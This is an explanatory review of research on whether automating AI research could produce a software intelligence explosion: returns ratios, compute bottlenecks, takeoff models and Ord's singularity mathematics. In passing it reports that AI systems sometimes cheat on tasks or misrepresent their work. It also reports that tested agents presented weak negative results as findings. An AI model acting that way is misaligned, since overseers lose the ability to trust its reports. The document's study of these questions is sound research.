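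Ho and Whitfill then tried a method that doesn't count papers. They used figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, when its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They estimated that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research spending and staff for the rest. With those weights, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. The efficiency with which language models use training computation grew about threefold a year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input gives an r of about 0.96, which is on the other side of the threshold.

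The difference between 0.96 and 1 is not statistically meaningful. If efficiency had grown 3.5-fold a year instead of threefold, r would be 1.09. The two methods measure research effort differently, and errors in those measures could produce either result.

The next table shows how much depends on the answer. It keeps β at 1.01 and uses the same initial growth rate as the worked case.

| Returns ratio r | Growth exponent p | Growth becomes ten times as fast | Efficiency becomes infinite |
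|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.96 | never | never |
| 1.02 | 1.02 | after 24 years | after 27 years |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | after 29 months | after 32 months |
| 1.39 | 1.39 | after 15 months | after 17 months |
| 1.9 | 1.9 | after 6 months | after 7 months |

If r is only slightly above 1, growth is explosive in the mathematical sense, but the explosion would take decades to arrive. Li and colleagues prove that if we can't rule out values of r arbitrarily close to 1, the average waiting time for the explosion is infinite, even if r is certainly above 1. This is because the waits for values barely above 1 are long enough to dominate the average. A forecast therefore also needs an estimate of how far r exceeds 1.

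### What is wrong with the data

The first problem Ho and Whitfill raise with their own estimates is that ideas move between fields. Language models rely on residual connections, which pass information past layers of a network and owe much to work on computer vision. A count of papers on language models leaves out that work, but adding every paper on computer vision would include a lot of research that never helped language models.

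Data from a single company have the same defect, since OpenAI also uses ideas from universities and competitors. Ho and Whitfill suspect that this makes r look too small. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than company research, so total effort grew less than the company figures suggest, and the same software gains took fewer doublings of effort. However, if most outside ideas fail at the scale of the largest models, they may contribute little, and the correction would be small.

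The measure of results is also poor, because software quality is known only as an average growth rate, not as a detailed record over time. Both methods therefore assume that efficiency improved at a constant pace, and Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for this weak. Progress may have sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. If it did, the data cover a period when the growth rate was changing, and the simple ratio of growth rates no longer equals r.

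### What may be wrong with the model

Even perfect data on the past might not settle the matter. Economists developed Jones's equation for economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year. In a software intelligence explosion, the research workforce would grow tenfold or more within a few years, and nobody has observed how research responds to such rapid growth.

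The equation also sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. With a λ of 1.40, it implies that replacing a thousand human researchers with a million equally good AI researchers overnight would make discovery about 16,000 times as fast and cut the doubling time of software efficiency from 4.5 months to 12 minutes. In reality, researchers would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The worked case avoids this implausible result by starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, but that leaves out the jump in labour that full automation would bring. Phil Trammell has proposed an alternative model that limits parallel research, though its parameters are harder to estimate.

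Ho and Whitfill share Ord's concern about intelligence and number. They say that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have little effect on the world. If greater intelligence helps research much more than greater numbers do, the true r could be higher than their estimates. But if A measured intelligence instead of efficiency, it would probably have grown more slowly in the past, which would make r lower. They don't claim to know which effect is larger.

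A more damaging assumption is that computing power for experiments keeps growing alongside research labour, as it did in the historical data. A software explosion is defined as happening on fixed hardware, and AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as for running researchers. If computing power for experiments stops growing, only the labour part of the input continues to rise. Ho and Whitfill calculate that, with labour accounting for a third of the input, the effective returns fall to a third of r. An estimate of 1.9 becomes 0.63, and all their estimates fall below 1. This correction depends on a particular assumption about how far labour can replace experiments, but it is larger than the gap between any of the estimates and the threshold of 1. The evidence that r is above 1 is therefore weaker than the central estimates suggest.

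### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill want researchers to run experiments because more statistical analysis of the same records would add little. Some of these experiments would measure how much past progress came from better training data and how much from better algorithms. If most of it came from data, an AI workforce that only invents algorithms would accomplish less than the estimates imply. The two causes are hard to separate in existing studies because these analyse published papers, whose authors chose their own data and algorithms.

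Another proposed experiment would give researchers randomly chosen budgets of computing power and measure how many useful ideas each group produces. If those with small budgets did almost as well as those with large ones, fixed hardware would be less of an obstacle. A companion test would check whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they do, an AI workforce could do most of its research with little computing power.

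Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that very few organisations can afford the last test, because finding out whether an idea works at the largest scale means paying for training at that scale. They also suggest looking at who has made the important discoveries. If most came from the companies with the most computing power, that would suggest computing is the scarce input, but talent would be the better explanation if the same few people kept making them wherever they worked.

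### When AI does only part of the research

All these calculations assume that people have left the process. At present they haven't, so the feedback is weaker. We can represent partial automation with one more number, s, the percentage by which research labour effectively increases when AI software improves by 1%. Under full automation s is 1, because labour is proportional to A. If AI makes no difference to research, s is 0. For a given s, the growth exponent becomes

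p = 1 + sλ − β,

and growth is super-exponential if s · r is above 1. The loop therefore needs an s above 1/r. With an r of 1.39 it becomes self-sustaining when s passes 0.72. With an r of 1.2 the requirement is 0.83, and with 1.9 it is only 0.53. If r is below 1, even full automation isn't enough.

This is a simplification, because s would rise as AI took over more tasks, and the rise would speed up research for a while. Still, it explains how AI could help with much research without causing lasting acceleration. It also means that the growth law could change during the transition, with slower growth while s is below the threshold and super-exponential growth afterwards.

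Chan and colleagues state that the productivity gains from automated AI research have not yet reached the threshold needed for the loop to sustain itself, though newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, a July 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. Whitfill co-wrote that paper, and Davidson and Eth co-wrote the one by Chan and colleagues. A fairly small group has written much of this literature, so agreement between the papers is weaker support than agreement between independent teams would be.

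### What the companies report

The most recent figures on how much AI contributes to AI research come from the companies themselves. Anthropic says that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. It also reports the share of its research and development that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision. According to Chan and colleagues, that share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

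Li and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's count, its AI agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of a human employee by mid-August 2026, and that staff were giving them more complex tasks. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of Chan and colleagues' paper, OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

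These numbers are self-reported by companies that compete for customers and investors, and Chan and colleagues' paper lists one of the two companies as an affiliation for three of its authors. Even if the numbers are accurate, none of them is an estimate of s.

AI's share of the work doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. If AI took over 26% of a fixed amount of research and finished it instantly, people would still do the other 74%, and the whole would go at most 1.35 times as fast. AI's share of code is an even worse measure of s, because AI systems may write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, and writing code is only one part of research. An agent's workday measures how long a program ran, not what it discovered. As Li and colleagues note, OpenAI warns in its report that the company also had more computing power over the period, and that people still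 steered the work and sometimes delayed it.

The rise from 1% to 26% in five months can't continue exponentially, because a share can't exceed 100%. The last few per cent may also be the hardest to automate.

Chan and colleagues report that the best AI systems can complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. One automated system generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. But GPT-6, OpenAI's newest model, fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced people can solve, and AI systems still sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI could carry out research projects that take months. Success at such projects would raise s but wouldn't show what r is.

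Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) had already warned in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the available data, mostly from tests of what AI systems can do, may not reflect how much they automate in practice. Better estimates would require figures that companies don't routinely publish. Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on the pace of progress and on how companies divide research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill had to guess this division when they put the share of computing at two-thirds, and their correction for fixed hardware depends on it.

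## What could hold automated research back, and how fast do takeoff models let it go?

Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed hardware cut their highest estimate of the returns ratio r from 1.9 to 0.63. The right size for this cut depends on whether extra thinking can make up for experiments that researchers don't have the hardware to run.

### Thinking in place of experiments

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company minimizing its costs will increase its ratio of computing to researchers by σ percent. If σ is 0, the company can't replace one with the other at all, just as a taxi firm can't replace drivers with more cars. The inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

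A standard formula turns σ into a prediction. If K is computing power for experiments and L is research labour, both set to 1 at the start, then

research effort = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and a is computing's initial share of research spending. The table sets a to two-thirds, Ho and Whitfill's figure for OpenAI, and keeps K at 1 while AI multiplies the labour.

| σ | Research effort after a thousandfold rise in labour | After a millionfold rise |
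|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 126 | 112,000 |
| 2.58 | 174 | 166,000 |

When σ is 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers achieve one and a half times as much, and the next thousandfold increase adds almost nothing. When σ is 1, research effort grows as the cube root of the number of researchers. Ho and Whitfill assume σ is 1, so their correction divides r by three.

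Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case means for growth. If σ is above 1, the shortage of computing eventually stops mattering, and growth is super-exponential whenever r is above 1, as in the simpler model. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and a software intelligence explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that case a fixed staff of people could set one off without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

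Whether σ is just below or just above 1 determines the long-run growth law, but both cases allow a large speed-up first. With σ at 0.9, a thousandfold rise in labour multiplies research effort by about 6, and effort can never exceed 38 times its starting level. With σ at 1.1, the same rise multiplies effort by 17, and there is no ceiling.

### Two estimates from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, and the companies' use of computing per employee rose by proportionally more than its relative price fell. This gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean that computing and researchers can easily replace each other.

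They then changed one assumption, treating the number of experiments a company can run at close to full size as the input that matters. A company's largest models keep growing, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. The cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ becomes −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments. Better algorithms wouldn't remove the shortage, because they make each unit of research computing go further but make the largest training run more powerful by the same proportion, so the number of full-size experiments stays the same.

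Neither estimate is strong, since both rest on 27 yearly observations. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. The figures for research computing are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that fraction to every company and year. This fixes the number of full-size experiments by assumption, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of the equation, so that estimate's very close fit to the data is partly automatic. The first estimate uses better data, but accounting for the size of training runs changed the answer completely, which shouldn't have happened if the first estimate's model were right.

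Arguments about how research works are no more decisive. With more labour, researchers can design better experiments and run more tests on small models. If they could predict full-size results from experiments a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many on the same computers. But that would be a one-time gain, and to keep progress accelerating on fixed hardware, AI researchers would have to keep improving at predicting large results from small tests. Sceptics reply that even researchers with excellent judgement must eventually check an idea at scale. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, because nobody knows whether the computing needed for experiments has to grow along with the largest models.

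*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists computing for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training new models as separate possible bottlenecks, along with data and human labour. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a limit on how much research can be done in parallel, which would remain even if computing were plentiful. It still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, though probably later than standard growth models suggest.

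### Tasks that only people can do

Research labour can also be a bottleneck if AI can do most research tasks but not all. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled this problem for whole economies in 2017. In their model, production consists of many tasks that can't easily replace one another, and machines take over more of them over time. Rapid progress in the automated tasks makes their output cheap and abundant, so the remaining tasks eventually make up most of the cost and determine how fast the economy can grow. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

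It is easy to work out how tight the limit is. Suppose AI does a share α of all research tasks infinitely fast, and a fixed staff moves to the tasks that are left. If σ now measures how well one research task can replace another, research becomes at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times as productive as before. With nine-tenths of the tasks automated and σ at zero, the limit is tenfold, as in the example that Thorstad borrowed. With σ at 0.5 it is a hundredfold, and with σ at 0.61, a value that Epoch AI uses in its own economic model, it is about 370-fold.

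So research can speed up enormously even if a few tasks remain unautomated, but any fixed share of unautomated tasks limits the speed-up, which rules out lasting super-exponential growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones therefore emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth. In later work, Benjamin Jones (2025), not the Charles Jones of the growth equation, names three things that determine how much AI speeds up any field of research: the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks.

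### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

But the share of tasks that AI does can grow. If AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks, the ceiling keeps rising, and the key question is how fast it rises. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026), from the research organisation GovAI, models AI research around this point.

Like Ho and Whitfill, Tadepalli objects that in Jones's equation enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli therefore splits AI progress into *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency*, how much work AI does per unit of computing on the tasks it can already do.

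Automated research can keep speeding up only if AI becomes both more efficient and more capable. If AI only becomes more efficient, it does the automated tasks with less computing, but the tasks left to people still slow research down. If it only becomes more capable, a fixed number of chips has to cover more tasks. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough computing to do the work of 9,000 more. Even if AI learns to do every task, the laboratory has the equivalent of only 10,000 researchers. With a fixed number of chips, the number of AI researchers can grow only through efficiency, much as the number of human inventors in Kremer's model grew through births.

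In the model, both depend on the level of AI technology, A. The share of tasks that only people can do falls as A^(−μ), and efficiency rises as A^η. With λ and β as in Jones's equation, growth is super-exponential, and A becomes infinite at a finite date, only if

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β.

The first condition is the usual one, that r must exceed 1, applied to the cost of running AI. The second concerns capability and is easier to meet when tasks can partly replace one another. The slower of these two kinds of progress determines how fast growth accelerates in the long run. AI never takes over every task in this model, so full automation is unnecessary if the human share shrinks fast enough.

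Tadepalli then turned each condition into a ratio that has to exceed 1. For efficiency, the ratio compares the growth rates of AI efficiency and research staff. The computing needed to run AI at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while staff at the leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so Tadepalli measured capability indirectly. He used the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. If research tasks are distributed by length in the way METR's test tasks are, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli attributed a little under half of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to more computing,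 and arrived at a capability ratio of 3.45.

All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values.

| Conditions met | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| Both, so growth explodes | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it is only the share of combinations that led to one, and these were drawn from ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The more reliable result is that efficiency was the slower of the two in 80% of the combinations. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves range from about 9% a year, in a study that counts only improvements that help at every scale, to more than threefold a year. None of the combinations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest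 fifth.

Even so, the paper leaves out the computing needed for experiments, which may be the tightest constraint. The model includes only the computing that runs AI researchers, and Tadepalli acknowledges that it omits experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, growth would stall even if both conditions held. The model also understates one possible source of acceleration, because it counts an AI system with better judgement than any person about which research to pursue only as a gain in efficiency.

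The capability ratio also assumes that an AI system that can do a ten-hour task can do every shorter one, because Tadepalli ranks tasks by length alone. If some short decisions are harder for AI than long stretches of programming, the human share will shrink more slowly than the horizon suggests.

### Six days with a research question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of unevenness. In most tests of AI research, an agent tries to improve a score that a program can check. In others, anonymous reviewers judge papers written by AI, but acceptance depends a good deal on luck. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only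 those that are accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. They gave each question to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, computers for experiments and access to the open web. Those researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

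The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions close to the original authors', but they ruled these out based on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again. They stopped with hours left and less than half of the money spent, even though their own automated reviews had never recommended acceptance. When those reviews pointed out a design flaw, the agents usually added a caveat instead of redesigning the experiment.

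Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were grading a machine's work. They may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one paper with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures probably aren't specific to one model or set of tools. Newer models have already come out, and the team plans further tests.

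The result suggests that in mid-2026 the tasks left to people included judging when a problem is solved and when to start again. These decisions may take a person only minutes, so a measure of task length would barely reflect them, but a wrong one can waste days of an agent's work.

### Software and chips together

The discussion so far has assumed fixed hardware. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model software and chip research as speeding each other up, since better chips can run more AI researchers.

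In a simplified version with two fields, research labour is proportional to software efficiency times chip performance, and AI does all the research in both fields. Each field has a returns ratio, the number of times its performance doubles for each doubling of research effort. Growth is exponential if the two ratios add up to exactly 1 and super-exponential if they add up to more. With ratios of 0.8 for software and 0.3 for chips, neither field could sustain an explosion alone, but the sum is 1.1, so together they produce super-exponential growth.

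A real chip industry would probably contribute more than that. In Bloom and colleagues' data, transistor density doubled nearly five times for each doubling of research effort. Even if a doubling of AI labour had only 5% of its full effect on chip research, chips would add about 0.25 to the sum. If software's own ratio were 0.8, the sum would then be 1.05.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report a similar result from a simulation fitted to recent trends. In the simulation, full automation of software research, with just 5% automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough, the same requirement as in Tadepalli's model.

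The two-field sum makes hardware look better than it is, because it leaves out the time and money needed to build factories and make the chips. So a hardware loop that passes the threshold could still take years to matter. But more chips would ease the shortage of computing power for experiments, which is the strongest objection to an explosion in software alone.

### How much progress fits into a year

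Takeoff models combine these pieces to forecast how long the transition would last. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, was an influential early one. Its main inputs are the computing power needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task, the smaller amount needed for AI that can do a fifth of them, and the growth of investment, hardware and software. The model represents research with equations like Jones's, includes bottlenecks between tasks, and assumes research speeds up as AI does more of it. Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. The forecast ends at full automation, so it doesn't cover the software intelligence explosion that could begin at that stage.

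The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) follows progress further, through three stages. The group earlier published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. In the newer model, AI first automates coding, then research taste (judgement about which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing), and the third stage is an intelligence explosion. Its milestones include an "Automated Coder", which fully automates coding, and, much later, superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

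When the model came out, it forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumes a smaller speedup from partly automating research. Three months later, AI Futures Project reported that its forecasts had moved earlier again. Until then, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had expected an Automated Coder in late 2029. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were strong at first-stage work and failed mainly at second-stage work, so good progress in coding may be weak evidence of how soon the second stage will end.

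*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, models what happens after full automation. It starts from Jones's equation and uses three main inputs: how much software progress speeds up as soon as AI takes over the research, the returns ratio r, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Tadepalli lists their central value for r as 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

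Each of those years stands for a year of combined hardware and software progress at the recent pace. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that pace at roughly tenfold a year in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, with better algorithms contributing about threefold. At these rates, three years of progress amount to a thousandfold gain, and software improvements alone would take more than six years to produce the same gain.

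The next table puts the same figures into Jones's equation, with β set to 1, fixed hardware and no limit on how good software can get. It shows how many years of total progress software alone would deliver in the first year after full automation.

| Immediate speed-up of software research | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2-fold | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 4-fold | 1.4 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
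| 8-fold | 2.2 | 3.8 | infinite after 7 months |

Over a single year, the immediate speed-up can matter more than the growth law. An eightfold jump followed by slowing growth (r = 0.8) gives 2.2 years of progress, while a twofold jump followed by super-exponential growth (r = 1.2) gives only 1.3. A very fast takeoff therefore wouldn't prove that progress was super-exponential. The size of the jump depends on how scarce computing for experiments is. If σ is 0.5 and computing makes up two-thirds of research spending, even unlimited AI labour can't speed up research by more than half, which rules out the lower three rows.

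In the bottom right corner of the table, the amount of progress depends entirely on where software stops improving. If the limit is a millionfold gain, software would make six years' worth of progress in 6.4 months before the explosion stopped. A limit of ten billionfold would allow ten years' worth and take 6.8 months to reach, less than two weeks longer. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S-shape long before any singularity, but they say nobody knows at what point frictions would start to slow automated AI research.

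Davidson and Houlden estimated the limit by asking various people how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain and having others review the answers. In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the author who made these estimates called them especially speculative. He agreed it was fair to say that the true uncertainty was much larger than they had allowed for in their simulations, and that a wider range would make really dramatic explosions more likely.

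## Does super-exponential growth have to reach infinity at a finite date?

No, although growth does reach infinity at a finite date under the standard equation for automated research, dA/dt = kA^p, when p is above 1. Ord shows that this result depends on the particular formula and on treating improvement as continuous. Under other formulas, growth can overtake every exponential and still be finite at every date. He argues that this becomes the normal outcome once a model includes the time each round of AI improvement takes.

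### Adding up the climb

Ord starts from the general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that gives the speed of progress at each level of capability A. While A climbs by a small amount dA, its speed is f(A), so that part of the climb takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up all the parts, from the starting level A₀ upwards without end, gives the time it takes to reach infinity:

T = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

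A becomes infinite at date T if this integral is finite, and stays finite at every date if the integral is infinite. The function f must also stay above zero, because growth stops at any level where f falls to zero.

For f = kA^p, the integral is finite when p is above 1 (hyperbolic growth) and infinite when p is 1 (exponential growth), as expected.

Super-exponential growth requires less. The growth rate is f(A)/A, and it only has to rise without limit as A grows. A function can therefore outgrow A, which makes growth super-exponential, without outgrowing it by enough to make the integral finite. Ord's example is

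dA/dt = A log A.

Under this equation, A takes 0.69 units of time to go from 2 to 4, 0.41 to go from 4 to 8 and 0.29 to go from 8 to 16. When n is large, the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n units. These times shrink towards zero, but the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … has no upper limit, so infinitely many doublings take for ever and A is finite at every date. The solution is the double exponential A(t) = A₀^exp(t), in which A squares itself at regular intervals. If A starts at 2 and squares once a year, it reaches 65,536 after four years and has 309 digits after ten.

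The next table, based on a longer one by Ord, shows how sharp the boundary is. It leaves out constants. T is the date of the asymptote.

| f(A) | Growth of A over time | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| A | exponential | no |
| A log A | double exponential | no |
| A log A · log log A | triple exponential | no |
| A (log A)² | exp(1/(T − t)) | yes |
| A^1.001 | 1/(T − t)^1000 | yes |
| A² | 1/(T − t) | yes |
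| exp(A) | −log(T − t) | yes |

Only the rows for A^1.001 and A² give hyperbolas, but the curves for A (log A)² and exp(A) also reach infinity at a finite date. Genewein and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write in a footnote that only hyperbolic growth leads to an actual singularity. The curve for A (log A)² grows faster than any hyperbola. The curve for exp(A) lags behind every hyperbola until the very end. If it starts at zero and becomes infinite after exactly a year, it has only reached about 17 one second before the year ends.

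### The form that Kurzweil preferred

Ord reports that Kurzweil had already proposed A log A in 2003, in an exchange with Vinge and Moravec published on Kurzweil's website as "Singularity math trialogue". Kurzweil thought A log A more plausible than A raised to any power above 1 because it avoids infinite knowledge, which he found hard to imagine.

That is a weak reason to prefer one formula to the other. A double exponential also passes every finite limit, so if the world is finite, both formulas must eventually fail. The quantity that squares itself once a year, starting from 2, exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰, a little after its eighth year.

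Kurzweil's other argument, which Ord arrived at independently, is better. The two factors in A log A might have different causes. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one becomes slightly more productive as A grows because there are more colleagues to learn from. If each researcher's output rises with the logarithm of A, the speed of progress is proportional to A log A.

Ord admits that this leaves only a narrow range between exponential growth and growth with an asymptote. Moravec, who studied the closely related equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x), found that raising (1 + log x) to the power 1.01 produces an asymptote at t = 100. With a slight fishing-out effect, in which ideas become harder to find in proportion to A^0.01, the speed falls to A^0.99 · log A, and growth is eventually slower than exponential. On these grounds alone, Ord would have treated A log A as an interesting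 footnote, but he thinks growth of this kind is likely because improvement comes in rounds.

### Improvement in rounds

AI systems improve their successors in rounds rather than continuously. A person or AI system has an idea, tests it, trains a new model with it and puts that model to work on research. Only then can the improvement help produce the next one. Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are short enough to ignore, but a round of AI development may last months.

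Let Aₙ be the capability of AI after n rounds. The equation dA/dt = f(A) then becomes

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ).

Each round adds a finite amount, and only finitely many rounds of equal length fit before any date, so A can never become infinite, whatever f is. For example, if f = A² and A starts at 1, the continuous curve is a hyperbola that becomes infinite after one year. With one round a year, A is only 2 at that date, and over the following years it grows to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3.3 million. With ten rounds a year, each adding a tenth as much, A is 6.1 after one year. Adding bank interest more often also produces a larger total, but the difference is much smaller.

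In this setting, A log A is no longer special. Every function that grows faster than A produces super-exponential growth, but none produces an asymptote. The function A² gives a double exponential, and exp(A) gives a tower of exponentials that gains a level each round.

### Ord's theorem

The rounds may also get shorter. Ord calls the time it takes to complete one full round, from one AI system to the successor it helped build, the *generation time*. He borrows the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Let Tₙ be the length of round n and ΔAₙ the capability it adds. His theorem is that A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

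ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite.

For A to reach infinity at a finite date, infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, and the gains from those rounds must add up without limit. If only finitely many rounds fit before a given date, A is a finite sum of finite gains. If infinitely many fit but their gains add up to a finite total, A never passes that total. Ord names the condition on time after Zeno, the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite journey.

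A large surplus on one condition cannot make up for a shortfall on the other, as two of Ord's examples demonstrate:

- *Huge gains, no infinity.* Round n takes 1/n years, and each round multiplies A by 2 to the power A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after the fourth round, 25 months in, it has 620 digits. But the times 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … have no finite sum, so A is finite at every date.
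- *Tiny gains, infinity.* Round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The times now add up to about 100.6 years, while the gains add up without limit. A becomes infinite at that date, even though it gains only about 516 in the first hundred years.

The examples also show that the theorem is a limited guide to danger. People would see incomprehensible change within two years in the first case but notice very little for a century in the second. The theorem determines whether a model has an asymptote, but a model without one can produce far more drastic change than a model with one over any period that matters.

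Researchers usually track an explosion by its doubling time, which combines the length of a round with the size of its gain. A one-second round that doubles A and a two-second round that quadruples it have the same doubling time. If gains grow quickly enough, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while every round still takes six months. Growth is then super-exponential, but it can reach infinity at a finite date only if the rounds themselves keep getting shorter.

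Yudkowsky's series of two years, one year and six months satisfies both conditions. Eth and Davidson considered a version of this for software, in which AI systems make their successors faster to train, but they don't suggest that training time could keep falling indefinitely.

### A three-month delay

Li and colleagues reach a matching result from Jones's equation, without dividing progress into separate rounds. They suppose that an improvement takes a time D to deploy. The number of AI researchers at work today then depends on how good software was a time D ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on how good it is now:

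dA/dt = c · A(t)^(1−β) · [kA(t − D)]^λ,

where c and k are constants. They prove that A stays finite at every date for any delay above zero, however short it is and however large the returns ratio r is.

The proof works through time in steps of length D. If the delay D is three months, the software of the previous three months determines how many AI researchers work in the next three. That number is finite, so the software can improve only by a finite amount during each step. The equation also contains the current software directly, in the factor A(t)^(1−β), but the exponent is below 1, so this factor can't produce an asymptote by itself.

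Growth accelerates despite the delay. If r is above 1, log A is eventually multiplied by r in every period of length D. With an r of 1.386 and a delay of three months, log A doubles, and software efficiency is therefore squared, about every 6.4 months. A thousandfold gain would become a millionfold gain after 6.4 months and a trillionfold gain after another 6.4. The long-run curve is a double exponential, like the one Kurzweil preferred. Reducing the delay to one month would reduce the squaring time to 2.1 months.

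That pace is a long-run limit, which growth approaches slowly. The next table gives solutions to the equation for the same λ and β, with a starting growth rate that would double efficiency every 4.5 months. The delayed column assumes that software did not improve in the three months before the start.

| Gain in software efficiency | No delay | Three-month delay | Steady exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
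| 2-fold | 3.9 months | 5.7 months | 4.5 months |
| 8-fold | 9.2 months | 15 months | 13.5 months |
| 32-fold | 12.3 months | 22 months | 22.5 months |
| 1,024-fold | 15.5 months | 33 months | 45 months |
| 1,048,576-fold | 16.6 months | 43 months | 90 months |
| infinite | 16.7 months | never | never |

A modest delay affects growth long before the asymptote. The delayed curve stays behind the steady exponential for almost two years, then pulls ahead. It starts more slowly because ideas become harder to find immediately, while the additional AI researchers arrive three months late. Even so, going from a 1,024-fold gain to its square, about a million-fold, takes ten and a half months here, well above the long-run time of 6.4 months.

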